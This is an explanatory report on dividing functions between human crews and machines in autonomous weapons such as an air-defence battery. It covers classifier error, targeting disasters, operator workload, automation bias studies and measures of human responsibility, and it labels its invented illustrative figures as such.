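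If a third of a classifier's flags are correct, whether it is capable enough depends on the function it is given. In review mode, a flag only prompts the operator to look at a track, and it may be worth looking at about 20 harmless tracks to find nearly all the missiles. In automatic mode, a flag starts an attack unless the operator stops it. The same classifier could therefore meet the first requirement for drawing attention to tracks but fall far short of it for choosing targets. The answer for review mode also assumes that the operator checks each flag, but people tend to accept a machine's output without adequate checking (automation bias).

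### Mapped targets and uncertain ones

Cummings argued in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the division of work should depend on how uncertain the target is. She contrasted fixed targets that planners have already mapped, such as bridges and buildings, with targets that move or appear suddenly. She illustrated each kind with a disaster that people caused.

In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, a US Air Force aircraft dropped a satellite-guided bomb on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring more than 20 people. The planners had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply warehouse about 500 yards away. The Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the review process failed to catch the mistake.

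The other case took place on 14 April 1994 over northern Iraq, where US fighters enforced a no-fly zone to protect the Kurds. Two US Army Black Hawk helicopters were carrying American, British, French and Turkish commanders and Kurdish personnel across the zone. F-15 pilots mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller in a US radar aircraft had given the helicopters permission to enter, but nobody had told the controller in the same aircraft who was talking to the fighters. One government investigation counted 130 human errors contributing to the shootdown.

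Cummings concluded that machines were already better than pilots at delivering weapons to fixed, mapped targets. The Tomahawk cruise missile can fly more than 1,000 miles and hit within metres of its aim point by matching the scene below it with a stored digital map. This form of machine vision is reliable and involves no machine learning. Errors occur only when a person picks the wrong target or enters the wrong data. Cummings thought machine vision was far too unreliable to identify moving and uncertain targets, and that people should identify them instead.

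The embassy case shows why a designer has to check each function separately. Guidance met the first requirement, since the bomb went where its users sent it. Identification failed, and a more accurate bomb would still have hit the wrong building. The Black Hawk case shows that assigning identification to a person is not enough to satisfy the requirement. Trained pilots looked at the helicopters and misidentified them under time pressure, with vital information missing.

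How uncertain a target's identity is matters more than whether the target moves. An anti-ship missile moves very fast, but a gun like the Phalanx can identify it fairly easily because few civilian objects skim the sea towards a warship at that speed. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, cites this type of gun to show that engineers can make an autonomous weapon highly reliable within a narrow range of lawful behaviour, but warns that systems built on machine learning can be very unreliable. A building does not move, but a school may open in it after the planners have finished the map. Identification is harder for the air-defence battery, because the missiles and drones it targets share the sky with airliners.

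### Machine recognition since 2019

Part of the 2019 article's evidence came from a simulator, where a deep-learning program misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine when they appeared in unusual poses. Overturned vehicles, though rare on the road, are normal on a battlefield. Cummings concluded that a weapon relying on machine learning to understand its surroundings would be "deeply flawed".

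Her verdict concerned the software of its time, and some of the background has since changed. Armed forces now use partially autonomous weapons in Ukraine, and companies have proposed giving weapons generative AI, which produces text or images. The defence company Anduril announced a partnership with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to "detect, assess and respond to potentially lethal aerial threats in real-time", which is roughly the battery's job. But most AI in weapons still follows fixed rules, according to Cummings (2026) in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*. Her opinion of machine vision has barely changed. She writes that it remains "far from achieving its intended functionality" and that engineers do not yet understand all the ways it can fail.

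Public evidence on how well machines now recognise tanks, soldiers or civilians in unfamiliar conditions is thin, because armed forces do not readily share the performance problems of their systems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* lists "poor reliability in unfamiliar environments" among the risks of AI-powered weapons, but as a premise for regulation and without a measured error rate. Cummings turned to self-driving cars instead, whose operators must report crashes to the US road-safety regulator. She sorted the crashes in California in 2023 by cause:

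| Cause of the crash | Share |
|---|---|
| Possible false detection: the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there, and another driver hits it from behind | 50% |
| Unexpected action by someone else | 33% |
| Missed detection | 10% |
| Planning mistake | 7% |

These figures suggest that false detections deserve as much attention as missed ones, but they are shares of crashes, not error rates, so they don't show how often a car detects something that isn't there. Some of the "possible" false detections may have been sensible braking that surprised the driver behind. Cummings argues that the share is still suspicious, because only about 30% of crashes between human drivers are of this type. A radar classifier in an air-defence battery might behave quite differently and, unlike the car, may face people trying to fool it.

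Her finding about boundary conditions is more useful for weapons. The developers had anticipated missed detections and planning mistakes, which together caused 17% of the crashes, but they discovered the other two causes only after the cars were on public roads. In San Francisco in 2023, a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car run by Cruise. The car detected her and braked but still hit her. It then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet, because it had no sensor for objects underneath it. If the engineers had never thought of a person being under the car, they could hardly have listed it as a boundary condition. The battery's engineers will also fail to anticipate some conditions.

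The evidence on generative AI is more alarming but also out of date. Cummings's 2025 paper cites a test in which GPT-4 planned a route correctly in about 10% of cases, or about 15% with a visual aid, and others in which image generators scored between 8% and 53% on spatial reasoning. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and its successors are much more capable, so we can infer little from these results about a weapon built now. Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says that generative models are often around 50% accurate and are unlikely to solve tasks outside their training data. The second point matters more for weapons, since war produces situations that no one has recorded. The 50% figure can't be used as a capability statement because it combines the two kinds of error and isn't tied to a specific function.

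### What AI developers say about their own models

In February 2026, two leading developers had to state publicly what their models should do in weapons. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted AI companies to allow any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop two exceptions, one for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that today's most advanced systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not reject such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical to national defence.

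Shah (2026), in *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, quotes an unnamed source close to the company who called this a judgement about product safety. The source said the models behave unpredictably in novel situations, which could lead to friendly fire or unintended escalation. Earlier on the day of Amodei's statement, a Pentagon spokesman had said the department had no interest in using AI to develop weapons that operate without human involvement.

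OpenAI reached an agreement with the department the same week. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company says that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons, but the contract forbids this only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI argues that the arrangement is safe anyway because its models will run only on remote servers, while a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. The company does not say whether the models would be reliable enough.

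Amodei's statement for Anthropic deserves some weight because the company was arguing against a use of its own product and risked losing a contract. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's chief technology officer confirmed that 90% of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by September 2026. But the statement gives no error rates and concerns general-purpose models. A classifier built only to sort radar tracks could be much better or much worse, and its makers would have to show which.

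### Whether a machine could judge proportionality

Identifying a track as a missile is either right or wrong, and investigators can often find out which afterwards. Proportionality is harder to test, because no fact they find later can settle whether the expected harm was excessive.

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua (2020) argues that a weapon that learned from experience might estimate civilian harm more accurately than people do. Armed forces collect more intelligence than their analysts can read, and it loses value as it passes slowly between planners and units in the field. Such a weapon could process the data at once and keep updating its plans. If so, requiring a person to approve every attack could make compliance with the law worse. Hua presents this as a future possibility and accepts that training a weapon for every eventuality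 could take impossibly large amounts of data.

Heather Roff and Richard Moyes took the opposite view in a 2016 briefing paper that Hua discusses. They wanted a person to make a legal judgement about each attack before the weapon moved on to the next, because they feared that people who approved attacks only in general terms would know too little about the place and time of each one. Cummings doubts that present machines could make these judgements instead. In her 2025 paper, she describes a factory that the United States bombed during the 1991 Gulf War. A sign in English identified it as a baby milk plant, but the US government said the sign was a trick and the plant made biological weapons. People still argue about whether it was a lawful target. Deciding that case meant judging Iraqi intentions from very little evidence, which she thinks no current drone could do.

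The factory case is mainly about identifying a target, but the same kind of uncertainty affects proportionality. The two sides are also partly talking about different tasks, because proportionality involves estimating the harm and the advantage, then comparing them. When the battery can hit a drone only over a village, software could predict where the wreckage will fall and how many people are likely to be there. Engineers could check these predictions against test firings and state their error rates, so a machine could well do this part. The military advantage is harder to estimate, because it depends on what the drone would have hit and how much that matters to the commander's plan.

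Capability statements fail for the comparison between civilian lives and military advantage, because the two have no common unit and experienced commanders can disagree about a close case without either being plainly wrong. A weapon programmed to minimize civilian harm, as Hua suggests, could do so by never firing. Engineers could instead measure how often a machine agrees with a panel of commanders and lawyers on past cases, but that would show only how well it imitates the panel on familiar problems, not how it would handle a new one.

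Nobody has measured the commanders' error rate either, as a supporter of Hua's view could point out, so nobody can claim to have shown that people do the weighing well. But an investigator can ask a commander for her reasons and judge whether they were reasonable given what she knew, whereas Hua acknowledges that the workings of the most advanced learning systems may be inscrutable. Until someone finds a way to test the comparison, the battery's designers can assign the forecast of harm to the software, but they have no basis for certifying that the software can decide what harm is excessive.

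## Checking that each agent can carry its whole workload

The second requirement is that each agent can perform all its functions together under realistic conditions. A battery operator may be able to reject a false flag, follow an interceptor in flight and answer a call from civil air traffic control separately, but still fail when all three jobs arrive in the same minute.

Machines' workloads need checking too. The invented capability statement for the battery's classifier covered up to 50 aircraft in view, and a raid by cheap drones could put more than that on the radar. Engineers can program an overloaded computer to handle the most urgent demands first, but then the designer has to know which tracks it would leave until last. People are harder to plan for, because they perform worse with either too much work or too little.

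### Peaks and idle hours

Automation usually lowers a crew's average workload, which helped airlines reduce the cockpit crew from three or more to two. It reduces peak workload much less, and sometimes creates new peaks. When an air traffic controller reroutes a highly automated airliner, the pilots suddenly have a lot of programming to do while talking to the controller and finding the right charts. Workload also peaks when a machine reaches its boundary conditions and hands its work back to the operator. If an enemy jams the battery's radar, the operator can no longer rely on the classifier and has to sort the tracks without it, probably during a raid.

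An organisation soon notices when a job is too heavy all day, but it may not notice an overload that lasts two minutes a month until it happens. Fire brigades deal with this by staffing each station with enough people to fight a fire, although the crew spends most of its time waiting.

Waiting is also a problem, because attention fades when little happens. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, treats slow operations as a separate problem for anyone accountable for an autonomous weapon, alongside very fast operations and large numbers of machines working in parallel. She suggests changing the tempo that people experience. Crews could rehearse slow missions in a speeded-up simulation, and a machine's log could condense the uneventful stretches and highlight changes. The battery's crew could work through a month of radar tracks in an afternoon and learn what a dangerous track looks like,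 but the operator on the night shift would still have hours with nothing to do.

Chirgwin (2026), in *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, argues that designers should ask whether people can sustain a workload for a full shift, not only at a given moment. Chirgwin gives the example of an imaginary mine where each operator watches more than 20 driverless trucks during a 12-hour shift, and proposes rotating operators between monitoring and more demanding work and sorting the alarms into four priority levels instead of 11 categories. Both remedies are sensible, but the mine's results are imaginary too, so they are not evidence that the remedies work.

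### Why a coherent role is easier to carry

The number of functions an agent performs is a poor guide to its workload, because two functions that use the same information take little more work than one. An operator who has just compared a track with the flight schedule already knows most of what he needs to warn civil air traffic control about it. If he also has to restart a failed radar, he needs a different display and different knowledge, and when he returns to the tracks he has to work out what has changed.

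Leftover allocation, which gives people whatever functions designers could not automate, tends to produce jobs made up of unrelated tasks. A person with such a job cannot gather information once and use it for several tasks. He also has trouble deciding what to drop when he is busy, because his tasks do not serve one recognisable goal.

In the battery, one operator could handle identifying aircraft, which includes reviewing flags, checking the schedule and talking to civil controllers. A second could look after the radar and the interceptors. Each would know the purpose of his job, and during a raid the first operator could safely ignore a maintenance message. The drawback is that the two would have to keep each other informed.

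### How many vehicles one person can supervise

Researchers have mostly studied total workload by asking how many drones or robots one person can supervise. As of 2021, US civil aviation rules generally prohibited one person from operating several aircraft, according to ASSURE (2021), a research alliance on drone safety. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites simulations in which one person controlled from one to 12 aircraft, depending on how automated the aircraft were.

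The usual formula for this limit, called fan-out, is

fan-out = N / I + 1

where N is the time a vehicle can run acceptably without attention and I is the time a person needs to put it right. If a drone can fly for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention, one person can look after ten of them (these figures are invented).

The formula assumes that the person turns to each drone the moment it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that a vehicle spends waiting, W:

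fan-out = N / (I + W) + 1

If each drone waits two minutes on average, the same person can manage only four. Drones wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that anything is wrong.

To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking enemy air defences. Most had flown aircraft, though none had operated drones in service. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with seven events that forced a change of plan and one with 13. Three people used each of the four versions of the support software.

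Delays from unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, and delays from queues averaged 35 seconds. Including these delays cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by 36% to 67%, depending on the software. Even with the most automated version, the number fell by 36%. That version worked much like the battery's automatic mode, with the computer arming and firing by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. In another version, the software pointed out busy periods ahead and recommended changes to the schedule. Its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little, but the experiment is good evidence that a person can be overloaded without looking busy, because he does not notice some of the problems he needs to deal with.

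The US military research agency DARPA tried much larger numbers outdoors. In November 2021, at an army training town in Kentucky, one commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones, some real and some simulated. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can. They estimated the commander's workload every five seconds, mainly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, were above the threshold for overload.

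Overload was more frequent than that average in some periods. On the day that important visitors came to watch, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and about 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. The longest unbroken overload of the trials lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and came the next day, when the communications network kept failing. The team had just restarted the system with 30 simulated vehicles, a small swarm by its standards, so the network faults added more to the workload than the number of robots did.

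There are good reasons not to apply the result directly to weapons. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped to develop the system. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model for visual workload, even though watching was a large part of the job. They recorded no periods of underload, but adding this fixed value to every estimate made low readings less likely.

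The work was also easier than judging targets. The software chose which robots to send and planned their routes, and the "hostile" people and objects in the town were printed tags that the robots' cameras could read easily. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the automatic selection. In one such case he had to pick out simulated drones by hand, knowing that launching a real one by mistake might injure the safety crew. Picking drones by hand under that risk is much closer to the battery operator's work than sending 50 drones to survey a street.

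Other people supported the commander by changing batteries, watching for danger and looking after the network. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another team in the programme, which divided its people into five roles. The commander planned the mission, a separate operator turned the plan into instructions for the swarm, and others looked after the swarm's health and the work in the field. A claim that one person can supervise 100 robots therefore depends on which team members one counts.

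The number of vehicles can also change suddenly. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 online volunteers seven-second clips of between four and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared in each clip, and the volunteers had to report its colour and rate their workload. Adding or removing two drones between clips made little difference to accuracy, but volunteers tended to rate their workload higher after a small reduction than when the number stayed the same. When the swarm grew by eight drones, they were less accurate than with a steady swarm of the same size.

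Hunt and colleagues tested only untrained people, and only on watching, a task they say designers could mostly automate. Their results still suggest that a crew's performance in a raid depends partly on what it was doing a minute earlier. They also consider it impractical to name one swarm size that people can manage, because the limit varies so much with the task. A weapons designer therefore can't look up a safe number of vehicles or tracks and has to work out the load for each job.

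### Twenty seconds a target

The best-known figure for the time people spend checking a machine's targets comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people as suspected militants. One officer said he usually spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was a man. The Guardian also published the officers' accounts, in which one officer recalled handling dozens of targets a day this way.

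The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants. It described its information systems as tools for analysts, and the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it was lawful.

The officers spoke anonymously about their own practice. In its reply, the army described what its rules required but gave no review times, so both accounts could be accurate if analysts did not follow the rules. Logs showing when each review began and ended would help settle the matter.

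If the 20-second figure is accurate, the number of reviews does not explain it. Sixty reviews at that speed take 20 minutes, so the officers had time to check more carefully unless other duties filled their day. They described pressure from their superiors to produce more targets. An air-defence crew has only seconds because a missile is approaching, but an analyst reviewing a suspect who is at home often has longer, so a 20-second review is usually the armed force's choice. Devitt notes that training can speed up practised reactions, but not the slow, deliberate reasoning that a difficult legal judgement needs. Even with enough time, a reviewer might not question the machine.

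### Working out the size of the crew

Estimating the load on a crew takes three figures: the number of decisions, the time each one needs, and the time available. The share of the available time that the crew has to spend working, called utilisation, is then

utilisation = (decisions × time for each) / (operators × time available)

The designer should calculate this for the worst few minutes that the crew is likely to face. Suppose the battery's operators have to review 30 flags in an eight-hour shift, at 20 seconds each. That is ten minutes of work, or about 2% of one operator's time, and the job looks almost empty. But suppose 12 of the 30 flags appear at once, and the crew has 90 seconds to review them before it is too late to fire. The reviews add up to 240 seconds of work (all these figures are invented):

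| Operators | Tracks for each | Work for each | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 240 seconds | 267% |
| 2 | 6 | 120 seconds | 133% |
| 3 | 4 | 80 seconds | 89% |
| 4 | 3 | 60 seconds | 67% |

A single operator would finish four tracks and leave eight unchecked. If he gave all 12 equal time, each would get seven and a half seconds.

Three operators could in theory finish with ten seconds to spare, but that leaves them too little slack. Cummings and Mitchell, citing three earlier studies, say that operators perform significantly worse when they are busy more than 70% of the time. Four operators are just enough to stay within that limit.

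The 70% limit is a rough planning figure. Utilisation does not distinguish between kinds of work, and a limit on how busy people can be over a whole session may not apply to a 90-second burst. A well-trained crew might cope with 89% utilisation for that long, but it would have no time to look again at doubtful tracks, which are the ones most likely to be airliners.

Small changes in the assumptions can change how many operators the battery needs. If each review takes 25 seconds, four operators are each busy 83% of the time. Adding a fifth hardly helps, because two of the five would still have three of the 12 tracks each. The battery would need six operators to keep everyone below 70%. The designer should therefore use review times measured with real crews under pressure, and consider the slow reviews as well as the average.

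Staffing for the peak also leaves each operator idle for more of the shift. Four operators sharing 30 flags in a shift would each be busy for about 0.5% of it. The armed force could give three of them other work close to their consoles, provided they can return and understand the situation in time. Designers could also reduce the peak, for example with a classifier that raises fewer false flags or a radar that detects tracks earlier.

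Adding operators doesn't reduce the commander's workload, because in review mode she decides on every attack herself. If the operators confirm eight of the 12 tracks as hostile and she needs 15 seconds to weigh the likely civilian harm for each (again, invented figures), she has 120 seconds of work and at most 90 seconds to do it. Even with four operators, the allocation still fails the second requirement until the designers give her more time or authorize a second officer to decide.

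## Checking the teamwork that the allocation creates

Four operators were just enough to review the 12 tracks in the invented raid, because each review took 20 seconds and the operator had nothing to do afterward. A real operator would also have to tell the commander what he had found. If each report takes five seconds (another invented figure), four operators are no longer enough. Listening to the reports on the eight confirmed tracks also adds 40 seconds to the commander's work, and she already had more than she could finish in time.

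The third requirement deals with this teamwork, which includes waiting, handing over, informing and checking. In the battery's review mode, the launch computer has to hold fire until the commander decides. At the end of a shift, the outgoing operator has to pass on his doubts about a track. Cummings describes a display for controllers of Tomahawk cruise missiles in which the area for redirecting missiles in flight also handles the related communication.

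Dividing the tasks differently changes the teamwork required. If the operator identified every aircraft himself, he would have no flags to check, but he would have to enter his findings into the launch computer and could mistype one. The designer should add all such jobs to the function allocation form and put them through the first two tests. Teamwork is "reasonable", a term with no more exact definition, if someone is able to do each job and can do it on top of all their other work.

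### What a machine lacks as a team member

People in a crew do much of their teamwork without being told. A radar operator who is unsure about a track says so, picks a moment when his colleague can listen, and tries to cope with events his training did not cover. Software does these things only to the extent that its designers built them in, and outside its boundary conditions it may keep producing worthless findings.

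The classifier also has no sense of responsibility. It does not worry about the passengers on an airliner or feel ashamed of yesterday's mistake, so the commander cannot count on it to look twice at a doubtful case as a conscientious officer would. Designers have to build such habits into the system as functions. For example, one row of the battery's form might require a warning whenever a track resembles no aircraft in the training data.

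The operator's sense of responsibility may weaken too. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that a computer interface can become a "moral buffer" that distances people from their actions, and that they may feel the machine is in charge. Her evidence is indirect and includes Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments, in which 70% of participants refused to give supposed electric shocks to someone they could see, but only 35% refused when the victim was out of sight. Milgram varied the distance to the victim and did not test the effect of software.

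Timing is another weakness. A person can usually tell when a colleague is busy, but most software interrupts regardless. If a message about the radar's cooling system covers the operator's screen while he is comparing a track with the flight schedule, he has to dismiss it, find his place and remember what he had already ruled out. In a raid, that could use up the time he needs for the next track.

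Some interruptions are justified, such as a late transponder reply from an aircraft that an interceptor is already chasing. The designer therefore has to decide, for each message, who receives it and whether it may interrupt other work. A crew can also reduce the need to talk by agreeing beforehand on who does what in each mode. When the commander orders "automatic mode", everyone should know from that phrase alone which tasks have been reassigned.

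### Approval, veto and limits set in advance

Armed forces usually keep people involved in one of three ways, and each requires different things of the team. A person approves each attack, can veto attacks that the machine has chosen, or sets limits beforehand and lets the machine work within them.

| Arrangement | Work before the engagement | Work during the engagement | If the person does nothing |
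|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Agree what evidence the display must show | The machine presents each target and waits; the person checks it and answers | No attack |
| Veto | Agree how long the machine must wait | The machine announces each attack and the time left; the person watches them all and stops the wrong ones | The attack goes ahead |
| Advance limits | Foresee the situation and set the area, period, types of target and number of shots | The machine keeps within the limits; people look out for changes that make the limits wrong | Attacks continue until the limits end them |

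When operators must approve every attack, requests queue up if many tracks arrive at once. A veto system requires fewer responses but almost as much thought, because operators still have to examine every attack to decide which ones to stop, and they must do so before a countdown ends. During the Iraq war, operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to Cummings. Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Besides the short countdown, Cummings blames confusing displays and poor training.

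Limits let people do the teamwork at a calmer time, but they are harder to communicate, because the commander has to express in coordinates and categories what she would otherwise judge on sight. They can also go out of date. If a storm diverts airliners into the firing zone, civil air traffic control has to warn the battery, and someone there must have the authority and the means to change the limits at once. Designers can also combine arrangements. In the battery's automatic mode, for example, the commander approves a period of automatic fire and the operator keeps a veto.

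In *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, Noel Sharkey, who chairs ICRAC, the network of experts behind one of the definitions of meaningful human control, grades the arrangements by whether they leave a person enough time and attention to reason deliberately. He could accept a person choosing among several targets that a computer suggests, if the person has time to deliberate. He rejects giving a person only a short time to veto a target. He also rejects having a person approve a single target chosen by the computer, which many people regard as the safe arrangement, because he thinks experiments have shown that people come to trust the computer's proposal and stop looking for evidence against it.

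### Automation bias and misplaced trust

Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when the operator confirms a charter plane as hostile because the classifier flagged it. In an error of omission, the person misses something because the machine raised no alarm. Cummings cites a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people watched simple gauges while doing a tracking task. Of the 40 participants, 39 made errors of commission, although they could have checked the advice and found it wrong.

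People can become worse at checking a machine as it becomes more accurate. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more checking errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. If engineers halve the number of targets the battery wrongly flags, the operator may approve a larger share of those that remain. The total number of mistakes could still fall, but by less than the engineers expect.

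People also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine that is right, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the finding. Cummings puts more of the blame on the display. It did not show how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending, so the crew had to compare readings taken at different times, and they believed the climbing airliner was descending towards them. Her explanation is more useful to designers, who can add a number to a screen much more easily than they can change how much a crew trusts the system.

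### Experiments with missiles and aircraft

The experiment that Sharkey cites tested a display for redirecting Tomahawk missiles in flight. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, trained 70 engineering students at the University of Virginia for about an hour and a half and excluded six who did badly in a quiz. The other 64 each solved two problems on paper. In each problem, a new target had appeared, and the students had to choose which missile to send to it from a table of missiles, existing targets and the time left to decide. In one problem, symbols beside the three possible missiles showed how the computer ranked them. For half of the students, the computer's first choice was wrong because the students had received intelligence that its formula could not take into account.

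The students decided significantly faster with the ranking but were no more accurate overall. Those who saw a wrong ranking gave significantly more wrong answers than those who saw a correct one (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce such a difference about once in 40 experiments). Some of the extra errors may have come from the problem itself, which included an additional fact to weigh. Cummings and Guerlain say the result suggests a bias but does not establish the cause.

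Sharkey describes the participants as operators and cites the result as evidence against having a person approve a single proposal. But they were students choosing from a ranked list, which is closer to the arrangement he could accept under the right conditions. He warns that ranked lists are particularly risky, and the experiment supports that warning better than it supports his case against approval. The experiment also concerned which missile to use, which is a question of efficiency, not whether a target was lawful.

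A much larger experiment tested identification, which is closer to the work of the battery's operator. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

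Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little knowledge were prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. A short introductory course could therefore make an operator trust the classifier too much. The levelling off is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both of the study's knowledge questions correctly.

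Soldiers might behave differently from the public, so in May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, where all the features were at least partly visible, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases and the public in 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers predicted rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public in rounds where the AI was wrong.

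The difference looks real, but its cause is unclear. During practice rounds without time pressure, the cadets got 77% right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, which gave them good reason to take advice. The difference remained after adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds measure skill only roughly. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful, but they did not test any training, and the two surveys took place three years apart.

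They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds. This probably overstates distrust, because the total of 2,108 rounds is about what we would expect if they counted every easier round with AI advice, including those in which people already had the right answer and kept it.

### Which remedies work

Some of the best evidence supports making people answer for their decisions. In a study from 2000 that Cummings describes, Skitka and colleagues told participants in simulated flights that they would have to justify their strategies and results. These participants made fewer errors of both kinds and performed better overall. An armed force could do the same by asking operators to explain a sample of their approvals after each exercise. This works only if the operators had enough data and time to decide well. Otherwise, they are back in the double bind of answering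 for findings they could not check.

The evidence on training is mixed. Cummings cites one study in support of it and another against. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It nevertheless recommends standards for what users must understand before they work with a system.

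Designers can also remove the recommendation and show only the information. In a 2001 study of ice forming on aircraft, which Cummings and Guerlain discuss, pilots with correct computer advice did better than pilots without any, but pilots with wrong advice did worse. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder, who ran the study, concluded that a display should not recommend actions unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Cummings and Guerlain followed this in their next Tomahawk prototype, which listed every usable missile and recommended none. The drawback is speed, since their students had decided more slowly without the ranking. The battery has little time in a raid, but on a quiet day its screen could show the operator a track's speed, height and transponder data before the classifier's classification.

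Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, according to a 2025 review cited by Kahn and colleagues. The review found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the output independently. Labels can also mislead people. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The researchers take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the advice was right or wrong at random under both labels, so the cadets were responding to a description unrelated to accuracy. An out-of-date test certificate on a real classifier could mislead an operator in the same way.

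Adding a second reviewer may help less than expected, because people often make less effort when they share a task. Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, though she notes that researchers know little about how this effect works when people act together through a computer. The battery can still split the workload among four operators if each track has one named operator who is responsible for it.

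### What a review adds

A review is worth having only if the reviewer rejects false flags more often than correct ones. Of the invented 1,000 tracks, the classifier flagged 9.5 hostile and 19.8 harmless ones on average. Suppose a careful reviewer rejects 80% of the false flags and 5% of the correct ones, while a careless one rejects 10% and 1% (these rates are also invented):

| | Hostile tracks approved | Harmless tracks approved | Hostile share |
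|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| Careful reviewer | 9.0 | 4.0 | 70% |
| Careless reviewer | 9.4 | 17.8 | 35% |

The careless reviewer's approval adds almost nothing, although the battery's records would show that a person had approved every attack. The careful reviewer helps a great deal, but he still approves attacks on four harmless aircraft, far too many beside an air route. He also rejects, on average, about half of one attack on a missile, which roughly doubles the number of missiles the team misses. A reviewer who tossed a coin would reject half the attacks on missiles and half the attacks on harmless aircraft, leaving the share at 32%.

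Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, measure something slightly different: how much of the outcome depends on the person at all. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. The entropy of an outcome Z is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of each possible result. For a choice between attacking and not attacking, entropy is zero when the result is certain and reaches its maximum of one when both are equally likely. The person's share of causal responsibility, meaning actual influence and not legal liability, is then

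Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

where Y stands for everything the machine has sensed, concluded and selected, and H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains for someone who knows Y. If the operator approves every flag, anyone who knows the flags knows the attacks, so nothing remains uncertain and he scores zero. If he ignores the machine completely and his decisions are unrelated to its findings, he scores one.

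If the battery never attacks an unflagged track, the formula gives about 29% for the careful reviewer and 6% for the careless one. Even the careful reviewer scores low because the classifier alone determines what happens to the 971 tracks it does not flag. The coin-tosser would score about 27%, almost as much as the careful reviewer, without making any attack more likely to hit a missile. The score does not measure whether a reviewer's influence does any good, so a designer also needs the hostile share.

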